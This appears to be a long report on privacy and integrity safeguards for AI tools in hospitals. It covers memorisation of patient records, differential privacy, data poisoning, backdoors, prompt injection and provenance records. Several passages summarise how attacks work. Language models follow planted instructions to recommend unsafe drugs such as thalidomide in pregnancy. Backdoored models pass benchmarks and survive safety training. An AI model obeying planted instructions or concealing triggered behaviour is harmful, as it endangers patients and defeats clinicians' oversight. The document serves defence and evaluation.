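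Tonekaboni and colleagues found no statistically significant sign of membership in EHRMamba2 either. The model did predict sensitive diagnoses better when given more of a patient's record. For infectious diseases, its AUROC rose from 0.55 with basic demographics to 0.74 with the first 50 entries in the record. (AUROC is the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) However, a doctor would also guess better with more of the record, so the rise doesn't show that the model memorised any patient's record.

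Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, avoided this problem by adding information that medical knowledge could not predict. They trained a model on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients, with one of two randomly chosen labels at the end of each record. Given the rest of a record, a model can predict its label better than chance only if it has memorised it. Their model showed slight memorisation, with an AUROC of 0.549 for training patients and chance results for everyone else. When they deliberately overfitted a model to 1,000 patients, it recovered the labels almost perfectly. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records might have a dataset closer in size to 1,000 patients than to 228,508.

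They also tested whether the model would disclose a training patient's diagnosis of depression. They gave it the shortest opening stretch of a record that matched only one training patient, left out any diagnosis of depression, and let the model continue. At its best stage of training, the model produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for training patients with depression and 16.8% for similar patients it had never seen. The rate was no higher for training patients, but the test could have missed some memorisation because depression often appears late in a record and the continuations may have stopped before reaching it.

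Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) report the most worrying result in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They took a general language model with about 9 billion parameters and trained it further on 378,035 identifiable notes, with names left in, from 192 US family practices. Someone who knew only public facts about a patient, such as age, occupation and marital status, could recover sensitive diagnoses at about the rate of chance. Someone who knew the patient's name, date of birth and latest appointment, as a billing clerk or relative might, did far better, with an AUROC of 0.91 for recovering an abortion and 0.82 for HIV. With those details, 95.9% of the notes the model generated contained at least one long passage copied word for word from that patient's own notes.

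A model might predict such diagnoses from age and sex alone, so Ronaghi and colleagues ran the same test on matched patients whose notes were not in the training data. The AUROC fell by 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV, which left prediction of HIV at about chance. Most of the disclosure therefore came from memorisation.

This experiment was close to a worst case. All the training patients had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the researchers tested the model before the further training that turns it into a chat product. That training might suppress copying. The AUROC figures cover only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, and 36% of the copied text was template wording such as lists of normal findings. The experiment shows that a serious leak is possible, but gives little idea of how common such leaks are among products in use.

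Doctors probably add to the problem when they paste an old note into a new one and change a few words, because the training data then contains many near-copies of the same facts. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that in general language models a near-copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and that the usual tools for removing duplicates leave near-copies in place. In the family-practice experiment, 37.5% of the copied passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

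### The patients an average hides

The average privacy risk can be low even when a few patients are severely exposed. In their membership study, Knolle and colleagues used seven datasets of medical images, electrocardiograms and health records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients and calculated how well an attack would work on each person. The attacker needed to have the patient's record, submit it to the model and see the prediction. The attack did little better than guessing across all patients, but it was almost always right for a small minority.

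Larger models left more patients exposed to privacy attacks. On a set of skin photographs, the share of patients with an attack AUROC of at least 0.95 rose from none with the smallest model to one in ten with a large model that took in more detailed images. The larger models also diagnosed better, so a developer who chooses a smaller model to reduce the risk gives up accuracy.

The researchers gave each patient the highest score among that patient's records, which inflates the scores because the maximum of several noisy numbers tends to be high. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), an audit of chest X-ray models using a similar method, checked this by assigning membership at random. Even then, the top 1% of patients scored about 0.606 or more. A score of 0.6 therefore means little, but 0.95 is far outside what chance would produce.

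The most exposed records came disproportionately from certain groups of patients. In a set of emergency-department records, those of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% as in the whole dataset. Records of Black patients were overrepresented by 31% and those of cancer patients by 18%.

The attacker still needs to have the patient's record already. Someone who has the man's head scan knows more about him than they would learn by finding out it was in the training data, unless that data came from patients with one particular disease. For the electrocardiograms and emergency records, Knolle and colleagues also tested the attack with only part of the record. It was generally less successful, but some patients remained highly exposed.

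### Differential privacy and its price

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Developers usually achieve it by capping each record's influence during training and adding random noise. Let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ in a single record, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

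The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is, and smaller values protect more. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

The definition limits how accurately an attacker can infer membership. Suppose D contains the man's record and D′ does not, and let S be the set of results that lead an attacker to name him as a member. The left side is then the true-positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate is at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, which is at most 1.7 percentage points better than guessing.

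The ceiling rises quickly with ε. At the same false-positive rate, it is 7.4% for ε = 2 and 54.6% for ε = 4, and above about ε = 4.6 it guarantees practically no protection. So a vendor that advertises differential privacy without stating ε has promised very little.

The attack on Llemr identified 1.46% of members, which is below the ceiling for ε = 1. This does not make Llemr as safe as a model with that guarantee, because 1.46% is the average result of one attack, while the ceiling holds for every patient and against every attack, including those not yet invented.

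Protection also depends on what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single scans and the man has three in the training data, his own protection is equivalent to ε = 3, and his ceiling rises to about 20%. In Knolle and colleagues' membership study, stronger privacy settings lowered the risk, but at ε = 1 some patients with several records exceeded the ceiling for a single record. Counting by patient would fix this but would require more noise.

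Noise makes a model less accurate, by an amount that depends on the task, the size of the dataset and ε. The loss is probably greatest for small groups of patients. Knolle and colleagues' paper on memorisation bias cites theoretical work suggesting that a model needs to memorise some records to do its best on data with many rare cases. If only a handful of training scans show an unusual kind of bleed, a method that hides the influence of each scan also limits what the model can learn from them. The model may therefore lose the most accuracy for patients from underrepresented groups, whose data is often among the most exposed.

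This argument gives the direction of the loss but not its size, and overall accuracy figures could easily hide it. Suppose an unusual bleed makes up 2% of all bleeds, and the ordinary version of the tool detects 80% of them while the private version detects 60%. That drop would lower overall sensitivity by only 0.4 percentage points. A hospital should ask for both versions' results by patient group before accepting a claim that the privacy protection barely reduces accuracy.

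### What the other safeguards leave exposed

Differential privacy does not protect patient data in a stolen backup or a misdirected report. More familiar safeguards address those risks, but most of them have little effect on what a model has memorised.

| Safeguard | Leak it stops | Leak it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Reading of stolen disks, backups and intercepted transfers | Misuse by anyone with a key or a valid login; data in use, since the vendor's software normally decrypts a scan to analyse it |
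| Least-privilege access (people and programs can reach only the data their task needs) | Browsing by staff; retrieval searches that return another department's letters | Misuse by people whose task does need the data |
| Removal of identifiers | Names in the vendor's copies and in the training data | Recognition from unusual details; membership inference |
| Local hosting (the model runs on the hospital's own computers) | Copies and logs in the vendor's cloud | Break-ins at the hospital; local logs; memorisation |
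| Federated learning | Collection of all the records in one place | Memorisation in the finished model; leaks through the updates |
| Contracts on retention and reuse | Storage and training that the hospital never agreed to | Breaches while the vendor holds the data; a vendor that breaks the terms |

Least-privilege access needs an exception for emergencies, and it works only while the data stays in separate records. Once a developer has trained a model on psychiatric letters, the hospital can control who uses the model, but it can't reliably prevent a particular user from getting output that draws on those letters.

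US health privacy rules list 18 kinds of identifier to remove from patient data, including names. *Building an Ethical and Trustworthy Biomedical AI Ecosystem* describes removing them as necessary but increasingly insufficient, because researchers have matched the remaining data back to individuals even with imprecise background knowledge. Head scans are harder to de-identify because they record the shape of the patient's face. Removing identifiers should still help against the attack on family-practice notes, which relied on names and dates of birth, although Ronaghi and colleagues warn that occupation, family relationships and medical history can also identify people.

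Removing identifiers can also make it harder to protect the same patients later. Knolle and colleagues found that models trained on a patient's old records sometimes shifted their predictions on new ones towards the earlier state of health. With one type of model, this happened for 2.25% of 65,402 later emergency records. Models trained on a patient's earlier records were also more likely to miss a new condition. The researchers did not test head scans, but if the vendor had trained its model on an earlier, clean scan of the man's head, the model might be less likely to flag his bleed. The hospital could avoid using the tool on such patients if it knew who they were, but without identifiers it usually can't tell.

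Local hosting reduces the number of outsiders who handle the data and, if the hospital restricts access, the number who can query the model. It does not change what the model has already memorised. A hospital that fine-tunes the model on a small set of its own identifiable notes could have a worse memorisation problem than it had with the cloud service.

In *federated learning*, several hospitals train one model together. Each trains it on its own records and sends the resulting changes, called updates, to a coordinator that combines them. The records never leave the hospitals, so there is no central store to steal. However, Knolle and colleagues note that federated learning gives no protection against the membership attacks they studied, which target the finished model. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such attacks succeeded against models that estimate age from brain scans,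 under both federated and ordinary training. Someone who can see the updates has even more information to use in an attack. Hospitals can add differential privacy to federated learning, but this also makes the model less accurate.

Contracts cover what the hospital cannot see, such as how long the vendor keeps prompts and logs, which subcontractors receive them, and whether anyone trains models on them. The Health Sector Coordinating Council guide says that a hospital's privacy officer or compliance staff must take part in AI decisions that involve identifiable patient data, and reviewing these terms is an obvious first task for them. Vendors usually promise to delete all patient data when the contract ends, but that promise may not cover a model already trained on the data. Before sending any scans, the hospital therefore needs to settle whether the vendor may train on them.

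## Keeping inputs, models and outputs intact

A hospital can keep a patient's scan private on its way to the vendor and back and still act on a wrong result, for example if someone has altered the scan, filed it under another name or tampered with the model that analysed it. Encryption and access controls keep many attackers out, but they don't show whether the original data was right. Integrity can fail at four places along the pathway.

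| Place | What changes | What the clinician sees | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live inputs | Someone alters an image or files it under the wrong patient, or the software picks up an old test result | A normal-looking scan or number | Barcode on the patient's wristband; age limit on test results; signature that the scanner adds to each image |
| Training data | An attacker adds or changes examples before the vendor trains the model | A tool that works as usual, except on the cases the attacker chose | Audit of the training data; separate tests for each group of patients |
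| Model and configuration | Someone replaces the model file or changes a setting, such as the score at which the tool flags a scan | More or fewer flags than usual, or no visible change | Signature check when the software loads; daily run of test scans with known answers |
| Outputs and actions | A flag attaches to the wrong scan, or an AI agent orders the wrong thing | A plausible flag, draft or order | Match between each flag and its scan; limits on what the agent can do; a doctor's approval |

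### Wrong patient, old result, altered image

The simplest input failure involves no attacker. A technician picks the wrong name from the scanner's list, and the archive stores one patient's head scan as another's. Even if every later step works properly, with the model detecting a brain bleed and flagging it within a minute, the radiologist calls about the wrong patient. Software can catch some of these mix-ups by comparing the scan with the doctor's order, but it would miss one between two men of about the same age who both need head scans that evening. A wristband barcode works better because the technician scans it while the patient is still in the room.

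Old results are harder to notice because they are genuine. Suppose the man takes a blood thinner, and the language model that drafts reports quotes his clotting test from last month. The number is his and unaltered, so it would pass an identity check. The software would have to show when the laboratory took the sample and leave out any result older than the limit clinicians had set for that test.

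Deliberate changes to images can be too small for a person to notice, as in Chang and colleagues' attack on BiomedCLIP. That attack relied on full knowledge of the model, which most outsiders would lack if the vendor kept its model secret. An attacker also has to reach the image after the scanner has made it, and the effect depends on which copy he alters. If he alters only the vendor's copy, the model may miss a bleed, and the radiologist will still see it in the original but later than she should. If he alters the archive's copy before the hospital sends it to the vendor, a visible change, such as painting out the bleed, could fool the radiologist too. The hospital could detect the first attack by comparing the two copies, but detecting the second would require proof of what the image looked like when it left the scanner.

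### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

Language models have an additional weakness, because their instructions and the material they work on both arrive as text. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that an attacker can type a prompt injection directly or plant it in a document that the model reads later, such as a referral letter.

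Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, measured how well prompt injection works on commercial models. They wrote 12 patient scenarios and ran each on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, three times with planted instructions and three times without, making 216 conversations in total. The planted text pushed the model towards a particular unsafe treatment, such as an opioid for a tension headache. For the most dangerous drugs, it also included invented research. They counted an attack as successful if the model recommended the treatment in its next answer.

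The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations, while the models recommended the same treatments in only 4 of the 108 conversations without planted text. All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku. Two turns later, 75 of the attacked conversations still contained the unsafe advice. The study's breakdown by level of harm is less reliable than these totals, because the number of conversations reported for the most harmful scenarios does not match the number of scenarios.

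The researchers then tested a refined attack on three larger models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They used one scenario, in which they tried to get the models to recommend thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. The models recommended it in 14 of 15 attacked conversations and in none of 15 ordinary ones. Five runs per model give only a rough success rate. For example, the attack worked on Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

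It is less clear how far this result applies to the referral letter. Lee and colleagues put the planted text in the user's own message, as malicious code in a web browser might do. Models generally give the user's messages a lot of weight, so an instruction planted in someone else's letter might work less often. An attacker who controls the browser also has little need to manipulate the model, since the same code could rewrite the answer on the screen. The experiment does show that these models' built-in safeguards could not be relied on to stop a planted instruction. No clinician reviewed the answers, so the experiment does not show how many would have reached a patient.

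Instructions can also be planted in images. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which instructions hidden in text or images made models significantly less accurate at detecting malignant lesions. The bleed detector does not process language, so it would not follow instructions written in the corner of a scan. If the hospital replaced it with a general model that reads both text and images, that model might follow them.

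### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature starts with a fingerprint, a short number that a program calculates from every byte of a file. If someone changes one pixel of a scan, the fingerprint changes. The signer combines the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the result. If the check passes, the file has not changed since signing, and the signer held the secret key.

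The check does not show whether the content was true when it was signed. If the technician picks the wrong name, a scanner that signs its images will sign the mislabelled scan, and the signature will pass every later check. The signature could even make the mistake harder to find, because staff may trust a signed file more. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, describes a more elaborate example in which an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to book real appointments and recite scripted symptoms, and a health system later trains its AI on the notes. Each note would accurately record what the person said, so the hospital could properly sign it. The researchers know of no precedent for this attack and give it their lowest confidence rating.

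Signing a model works best against replacement and corruption. The vendor signs the model file after testing it, and the server checks the signature before loading the file. The signature should also cover the settings. If the tool flags scans that score above 0.5 and somebody raises that threshold to 0.9, the model file's signature still passes, but the tool no longer flags bleeds that score between those values.

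The hospital in the example can't run this check itself, because the model runs in the vendor's cloud. But each morning it can send the vendor a few test scans with known answers, including some with faint bleeds that score just above the limit. This would catch many harmful changes to the settings, including ones the vendor made and signed by mistake, but not an attack that affects only rare cases.

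Fingerprints can also help with the scrambled key that attached flags to the wrong patients. The vendor could return the scan's fingerprint with each flag, and the hospital's worklist software could check that the fingerprint matches the scan it is about to move. Removing the man's name changes the file, so the hospital would have to record the coded copy's fingerprint alongside the original scan.

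If a model was already bad when the vendor signed it, the signature proves only that the bad model arrived intact. Goh and colleagues point out that an attacker can edit an open-source model to contain false medical facts without changing its benchmark scores. A hospital that downloads and signs such a model preserves the tampering, which is one reason to keep records of where models come from.

### Poisoned training data

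Data poisoning can make a model worse in general, but security researchers worry most about the *backdoor*. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, and then it gives the answer the attacker wants. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier that identified street signs correctly but labelled a stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point.

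Abtahi and colleagues draw on 41 studies to make three claims about the danger of data poisoning to healthcare, and these claims rest on very different kinds of evidence. They claim that an attacker needs only 100 to 500 poisoned samples, however large the training set, that attacks typically succeed at least 60% of the time, and that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice.

The first two come from laboratory experiments, where a 60% success rate means that 60% of inputs with the trigger produced the bad behaviour, not that 60% of attackers got what they wanted. Abtahi and colleagues also gave priority to studies that reported reproducible attacks, which leaves out most of what could be learned from failed attacks.

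Few of the experiments seem to have been medical. Abtahi and colleagues' table of evidence has a row for medical imaging, with 100 to 500 poisoned images and success rates of 70% to 95%, but its source is a later journal version of *BadNets*. The 2017 version used handwritten digits and street signs. The same row lists the test conditions as standard sets of everyday pictures plus "some medical imaging datasets", without naming them. Gu and colleagues also assume an attacker who controls the whole training process, while the insider Abtahi and colleagues describe, perhaps a radiology technician, can only add data.

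Abtahi and colleagues state that their detection times come from expert judgement, not measurement. The abstract gives a range of 6 to 12 months, but the conclusion gives "often 12-24+ months". One summary passage mentions the estimate in the same sentence as "empirical findings", which could easily mislead someone who reads only that passage. The real delay would depend on how many of the targeted patients a hospital sees and whether anyone compares missed diagnoses between patient groups, so a single range seems unlikely to hold for all hospitals.

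The paper also describes eight attack scenarios, none of which is a documented incident. The researchers rated their confidence in five as medium and in three as low. None met their standard for high confidence, which was direct support from studies relevant to healthcare.

### Newer experiments on language models

One large experiment provides good support for the claim about a fixed number of samples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times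 as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The threshold probably depends on the attacker's goal and when the poisoned data is added. Goh and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to bias a model's answers when the attacker added them during fine-tuning. Gibberish is also easy to measure but of little use in an attack on a hospital, since any clinician would notice it. The experiment used general text and models of up to 13 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how many poisoned images it would take to make a bleed detector miss bleeds in certain patients.

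Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises the study. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the study was done, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers to adversarial prompts, but does not make clear whether this means percentage points.

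This attack was weaker than a backdoor because its effect was modest and it took more text. In a training set as large as the biggest one that Souly and colleagues used, 0.001% would be about 2.6 million tokens (word fragments), or roughly six times the text in their 250 documents. But the attack was also more worrying because, as the review describes it, the false information needed no secret trigger. An attacker could publish false articles on the web and wait for a developer to collect them, without having to get a special phrase into a patient's record later.

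A bleed detector learns from hospital scans rather than web articles, so an attacker would need an insider or a way into the archive to tamper with its training data. Abtahi and colleagues add that a hospital that builds its own model still faces the insider risk, because the same insiders can reach the data.

### Looking for 250 images in a million

Abtahi and colleagues open with an invented case in which an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million, and the model learns to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. A developer who suspected this might check a random sample. The poisoned share is 250 in 1,000,000, or 0.00025, so the chance that a randomly chosen image is clean is 0.99975. For 1,000 images, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned image is

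1 − (1 − 0.00025)^1000 ≈ 0.22

The audit would therefore miss the attack almost four times out of five. To have a 95% chance of finding one poisoned image, the developer would have to check about 12,000 images, which would take 200 hours at a minute per image.

Even this assumes that reviewers recognise every poisoned image. Abtahi and colleagues expect carefully made poisoned images to pass all standard quality checks. If reviewers recognised one in ten, they would need to check about 120,000 images.

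Finding and removing one poisoned image would also leave the other 249 in place. Suppose, for illustration, that the result for gibberish held for images too, so that 250 poisoned images worked and 100 did not. The developer would have to remove at least 150 of them, which would mean checking about 600,000 images at random. An audit is more useful as a warning, because one poisoned image is a good reason to search everything else from the same source.

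Smaller datasets take less work to check. In a set of 10,000 images, the same 250 make up 2.5%, so a sample of about 120 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. A hospital could easily check that many before fine-tuning a model on its own scans.

Splitting a large dataset by source saves auditors work only if they have some other reason to suspect a particular source. If fifty hospitals each contribute 20,000 images and one of them contributes all 250 poisoned ones, a sample of about 240 images from that hospital would be enough. But auditors who don't know which hospital it is would have to sample 240 images from each of the fifty, which comes to 12,000 again. With federated learning, the records stay in the hospitals to protect confidentiality, which makes this integrity check harder because the coordinator can't draw the sample.

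### Why a poisoned model can pass its tests

Developers normally test a model on held-out data, meaning cases not used in training. In the attack that Gu and colleagues studied, the customer accepts a model if it reaches a target accuracy on such data, so the attacker designs a backdoor that does not lower that accuracy. If the trigger is a mark that only the attacker knows, it will not appear in the test data, even if the test is made larger.

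NYU Langone reports that the most popular open-source benchmarks failed to detect medical language models that had learned false medical information. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that GPT-4o scored about the same as usual on medical benchmarks after fine-tuning on poisoned data.

Goh and colleagues argue that complex cases are more likely than examination questions to expose a poisoned model's faulty logic. This is plausible for false medical facts, which might surface anywhere in a long answer. It is less convincing for a backdoor, because a model that reasons well until it encounters the trigger will also reason well through a test that doesn't contain it.

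Tests are more likely to reveal an attack when its trigger occurs naturally. In the invented lung-cancer case, the trigger is belonging to a certain group of patients, and any reasonable test set will include some of them. Suppose a bleed detector normally finds 87% of bleeds, and an attack makes it miss 60% of those in one group. In a test with 100 bleeds, 10 of them in that group, it would find about 82 instead of the expected 87, and a hospital could easily attribute the difference to chance. Within the group it would find 4 of 10, and a tool that hadn't been attacked would do that badly less than once in a thousand tests. The hospital therefore has to check each group separately, although if it checks many, one will sometimes look bad by chance.

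Comparing models is another way to look for poisoning. Abtahi and colleagues propose running the current version of a radiology tool alongside its two previous versions and other vendors' models, then having radiologists review cases where the models disagree about particular groups of patients. Some disagreement is normal, and the researchers estimate that even expert radiologists disagree in 3% to 5% of cases. They describe the method as unvalidated and have not estimated its cost. It also depends on real differences between the models. If two vendors built their tools on the same poisoned foundation model (a large general model that others adapt), the tools could agree on the wrong answer.

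Retraining does not reliably remove backdoors either. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. But in *BadNets*, a backdoor in a model trained on American street signs survived retraining on Swedish ones, and still cut accuracy by 25% on average when the trigger was present. Goh and colleagues cite work by the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors persisted through all three main methods for making language models safer.

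### Checking outputs and limiting actions

If a hospital can't be sure that its inputs and model are sound, it can still control what happens after the model has run. Where there is evidence for these later checks, it comes from laboratories and simulations, as it does for the earlier ones.

| Check | What researchers have shown or proposed | Tested against tampering in clinical use? |
|---|---|---|
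| Input checks | Goh and colleagues propose screening prompts for known signs of attack | No test reported |
| Signed models | Signatures reliably detect changed files; they can't detect poisoning that came before signing | No test reported |
| Held-out tests | Missed backdoors in street-sign models and false facts in medical language models | No; developers use them routinely, but to measure accuracy |
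| Comparison between models | Abtahi and colleagues propose it | No; its developers call it unvalidated |
| Output validation | A fact-checking program caught 91.9% of harmful content in a simulation | No test reported |
| Least privilege | Goh and colleagues recommend it for AI agents | No test reported |
| Human approval | Goh and colleagues recommend it for changes to records and for referrals | No test reported |

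*Output validation* means checking an answer before anyone acts on it. Alber and colleagues' fact-checking program, listed in the table, compared language models' answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. It missed about 8% of harmful answers, and according to the review about four-fifths of its alerts were correct. Harmful answers should be much rarer in a hospital than in a simulated attack, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the alerts there.

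A check like this works on statements that are true or false for patients in general. It could stop a recommendation of thalidomide in pregnancy, but it can't verify whether this man's scan shows a bleed. Some programs make errors easier to spot by producing more detailed outputs. Abtahi and colleagues describe an orthodontic program that turns a video of a smile into 13 points on the face and 8 measurements, so an anatomically impossible result would stand out. The bleed detector produces only a flag or no flag, and neither is impossible. The hospital can count flags and investigate an unusual week, but this would miss an attack that affected a few patients.

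*Least privilege* limits the damage from an error that gets through. Suppose someone plants an instruction in a referral letter for the drafting model to order a second scan. If the model has permission only to write drafts, the worst result is a bad draft, which the radiologist may miss. Goh and colleagues recommend a gate that checks every action a model requests against a list of permitted ones. The gate should be ordinary software outside the model, since an instruction that caused the model to request an action might also cause it to approve that action.

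Some permitted actions still need a person's decision. In an example from Goh and colleagues, an assistant that prepares a patient's discharge may draft instructions and propose medication changes, but a clinician must approve them before the assistant updates the medication list or places a referral. Under the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide, the hospital's board should define the highest level of AI autonomy permitted in clinical decisions without the board's specific knowledge.

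Approval helps only if the approver can see what is wrong. If the agent's request reads "second CT, as the referring doctor advised", but that advice was planted in the referral letter, a busy doctor has little reason to refuse. She needs to see the letter with the relevant passage marked. She also needs few enough requests to read each one properly, because automation bias is likely to grow when nearly every request is fine. Clinicians may overestimate how well they would notice a false value, so a hospital should test approval with planted errors before relying on it.

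Approval also takes time, and requiring it would defeat the purpose of the head-scan tool, because a radiologist would have to look at each flagged scan before it could move up the queue. The hospital accepts the risk of moving scans without approval because the radiologist reads every scan anyway and the main harm from a wrong flag is delay. But a mistake in paging a surgeon or stopping a blood thinner can reach the patient before anyone reviews it. For those actions, the software should record exactly what the doctor approved, including the patient, the drug and the dose, and sign that record. The ordering system can then reject anything that differs from the record, even if the agent has read another letter since the approval.

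## Recording where data came from and who is responsible

If a radiologist discovers in April that the tool failed to flag a bleed in March, the hospital needs to know which model checked the scan, what settings it ran with and which copy of the images it received. Staff can reconstruct the result only if the software recorded these details at the time.

A full provenance record links the source data, each transformation, the training set, the model version, the input and the output. It has two branches that meet at the model. The first runs from the training patients' data to the finished model and takes months or years to build. The second runs from a new patient's scan to the model's output and takes about a minute. The vendor writes nearly all of the first branch and the hospital writes most of the second, so neither can produce the whole record alone.

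### Standard formats for provenance

W3C PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is a general standard for describing the history of data. It uses named links to connect three basic elements. An *entity* is a thing, such as a scan or a model file, an *activity* uses or produces entities, and an *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. In the example, removing the man's name is an activity that "used" the original scan. The coded copy "was generated by" that activity, and the software that carried it out "acted on behalf of" the hospital's IT department. A program can follow these links back from one flag to everything that contributed to it, or forward from one model to every result it produced.

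PROV leaves open how much detail to record. For language models trained on clinical notes, *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Laitinen Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight types of event with minimum details for each. A record of data extraction, for example, needs the source system, the query, the time, the filters and a fingerprint of the result. A record of a training run needs the settings, the exact version of the code and the saved models. The vendor can share these records without the notes, so an auditor could check how it built a model without seeing patient data. The paper's worked example used 498,000 synthetic notes, which is a much easier test than old hospital data with no record of its history.

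Hospitals are more likely to encounter FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records between computer systems. Its Provenance resource is a form based on PROV. The form must identify at least one target (the item whose history it describes) and at least one agent, and it can also hold the time, the source entities and a digital signature. The agent can be a device, so the form can name the bleed detector itself and list the vendor as the organisation it acted for. A separate form, AuditEvent, covers events such as a radiologist opening a scan. Most Provenance fields are optional, so a hospital could comply with the standard by recording little more than the flag and the vendor's name, leaving out the model version.

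### Datasheets, model cards and the AI bill of materials

The record for each scan can link to documents that the vendor writes once for each model version, instead of repeating the model's whole training history.

A *datasheet* describes a dataset. In Laitinen Imanov and colleagues' format, it covers where the data came from, what period it spans, who or what supplied the labels, and how the developers kept training patients out of the test set. If the vendor of a bleed detector took its labels from billing codes instead of radiologists' readings, the model may have learned the billing clerks' mistakes. A *model card* describes a model, including its intended use, its results for different groups of patients, its known weaknesses and the plan for updating it. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues also want the card to link to a fingerprint of the model file, so that a buyer can check that the vendor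 released the same model it tested.

The AI bill of materials covers the whole product. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's May 2026 guide wants it to include:

- the name, version and provider of any foundation model
- a summary of where the fine-tuning data came from
- software libraries, with their versions
- outside services, hosting companies and subcontractors
- known limitations and ways the product can fail

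The vendor should update the list with each material release. If researchers find a backdoor in a foundation model, a hospital can search its lists for products that contain that model. The hospital also needs the record for each scan to identify the affected patients.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's companion guide from April 2026, *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide*, advises hospitals to ask for the bill of materials before they sign a contract. It also recommends that the list show which features use AI and whether they are switched on. Hospitals have discovered AI features that arrived in routine updates to medical devices and record systems without any AI risk assessment. The guide accepts "equivalent documentation" in place of a formal list, which makes it easier for vendors to comply but could leave a hospital with a different format to search for each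 product.

### The record for one head scan

Suppose the man has his scan at 21:14 on 3 March, and the model misses his bleed. A useful record might look like this, with the fingerprints shortened to four characters:

| Step | What the record holds | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Images 7c1e; scanner 2; 21:14; technician's login; wristband barcode matched | Scanner |
| Coded copy | Images b09a, made from 7c1e; de-identification software 4.2; 21:15 | Hospital's software |
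| Model | Version 3.1; model file e55d; flags scores above 0.5; link to the datasheet for training set 12 | Vendor |
| Output | Input b09a; score 0.31; "checked, nothing found"; 21:16 | Vendor |
| Queue | Message received at 21:16; scan not moved | Worklist software |
| Reading | Images 7c1e opened at 22:40; no flag on screen; report describes a bleed | Radiologist's workstation |

The fingerprint b09a appears in both the hospital's and the vendor's entries, which shows that the model received the file the hospital sent. The scan then waited 84 minutes. Without the output entry, staff couldn't tell whether the model had missed the bleed or never received the scan.

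Suppose the vendor discovers on 15 March that version 3.1, installed on 1 March, often misses thin bleeds. The Council's May guide requires the hospital to work out which patients the fault may have affected, which decisions relied on the faulty outputs and how long the problem lasted. At 30 head scans a day, the hospital has sent the vendor about 420 scans since the update. If the vendor updated every server at once, staff can use the scan dates to identify the patients whose scans version 3.1 processed. If it updated a few servers first, both versions ran at the same time for a while, and staff need the version number on each result.

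Suppose radiologists found bleeds in 42 of the 420 scans and the model left 18 of those unflagged. The vendor can run the 18 through the previous version. If that version flags 12 of them, those 12 patients probably waited longer because of the update, while the other six would have waited anyway. Staff can review the 12 cases first. The vendor should also rerun the other unflagged scans, in case radiologists missed a bleed too. This requires having kept the old model and the coded scans.

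The same method works for training data once someone has discovered that the data was poisoned. For example, if one hospital supplied poisoned scans, investigators can use the datasheets to find which model versions were trained on them.

The record also has limits as evidence. Like a signature, it can't correct a mistake made at the start, such as scanning the wrong wristband. The vendor writes the model entry, and even if the vendor signs it, the hospital can't independently confirm that version 3.1 produced the score. The record also doesn't show why the model scored the scan at 0.31, or whether the 84 minutes harmed the man, since the bleed might have harmed him before he reached the scanner.

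### What a decision log must hold

A decision log also records what people did with the output. It needs at least the input version, the model version, the output, the clinician's action and the reason for it. The Council's May guide mentions the last three as evidence for defending a malpractice claim. Without the input and model versions, nobody can reproduce the output the clinician saw.

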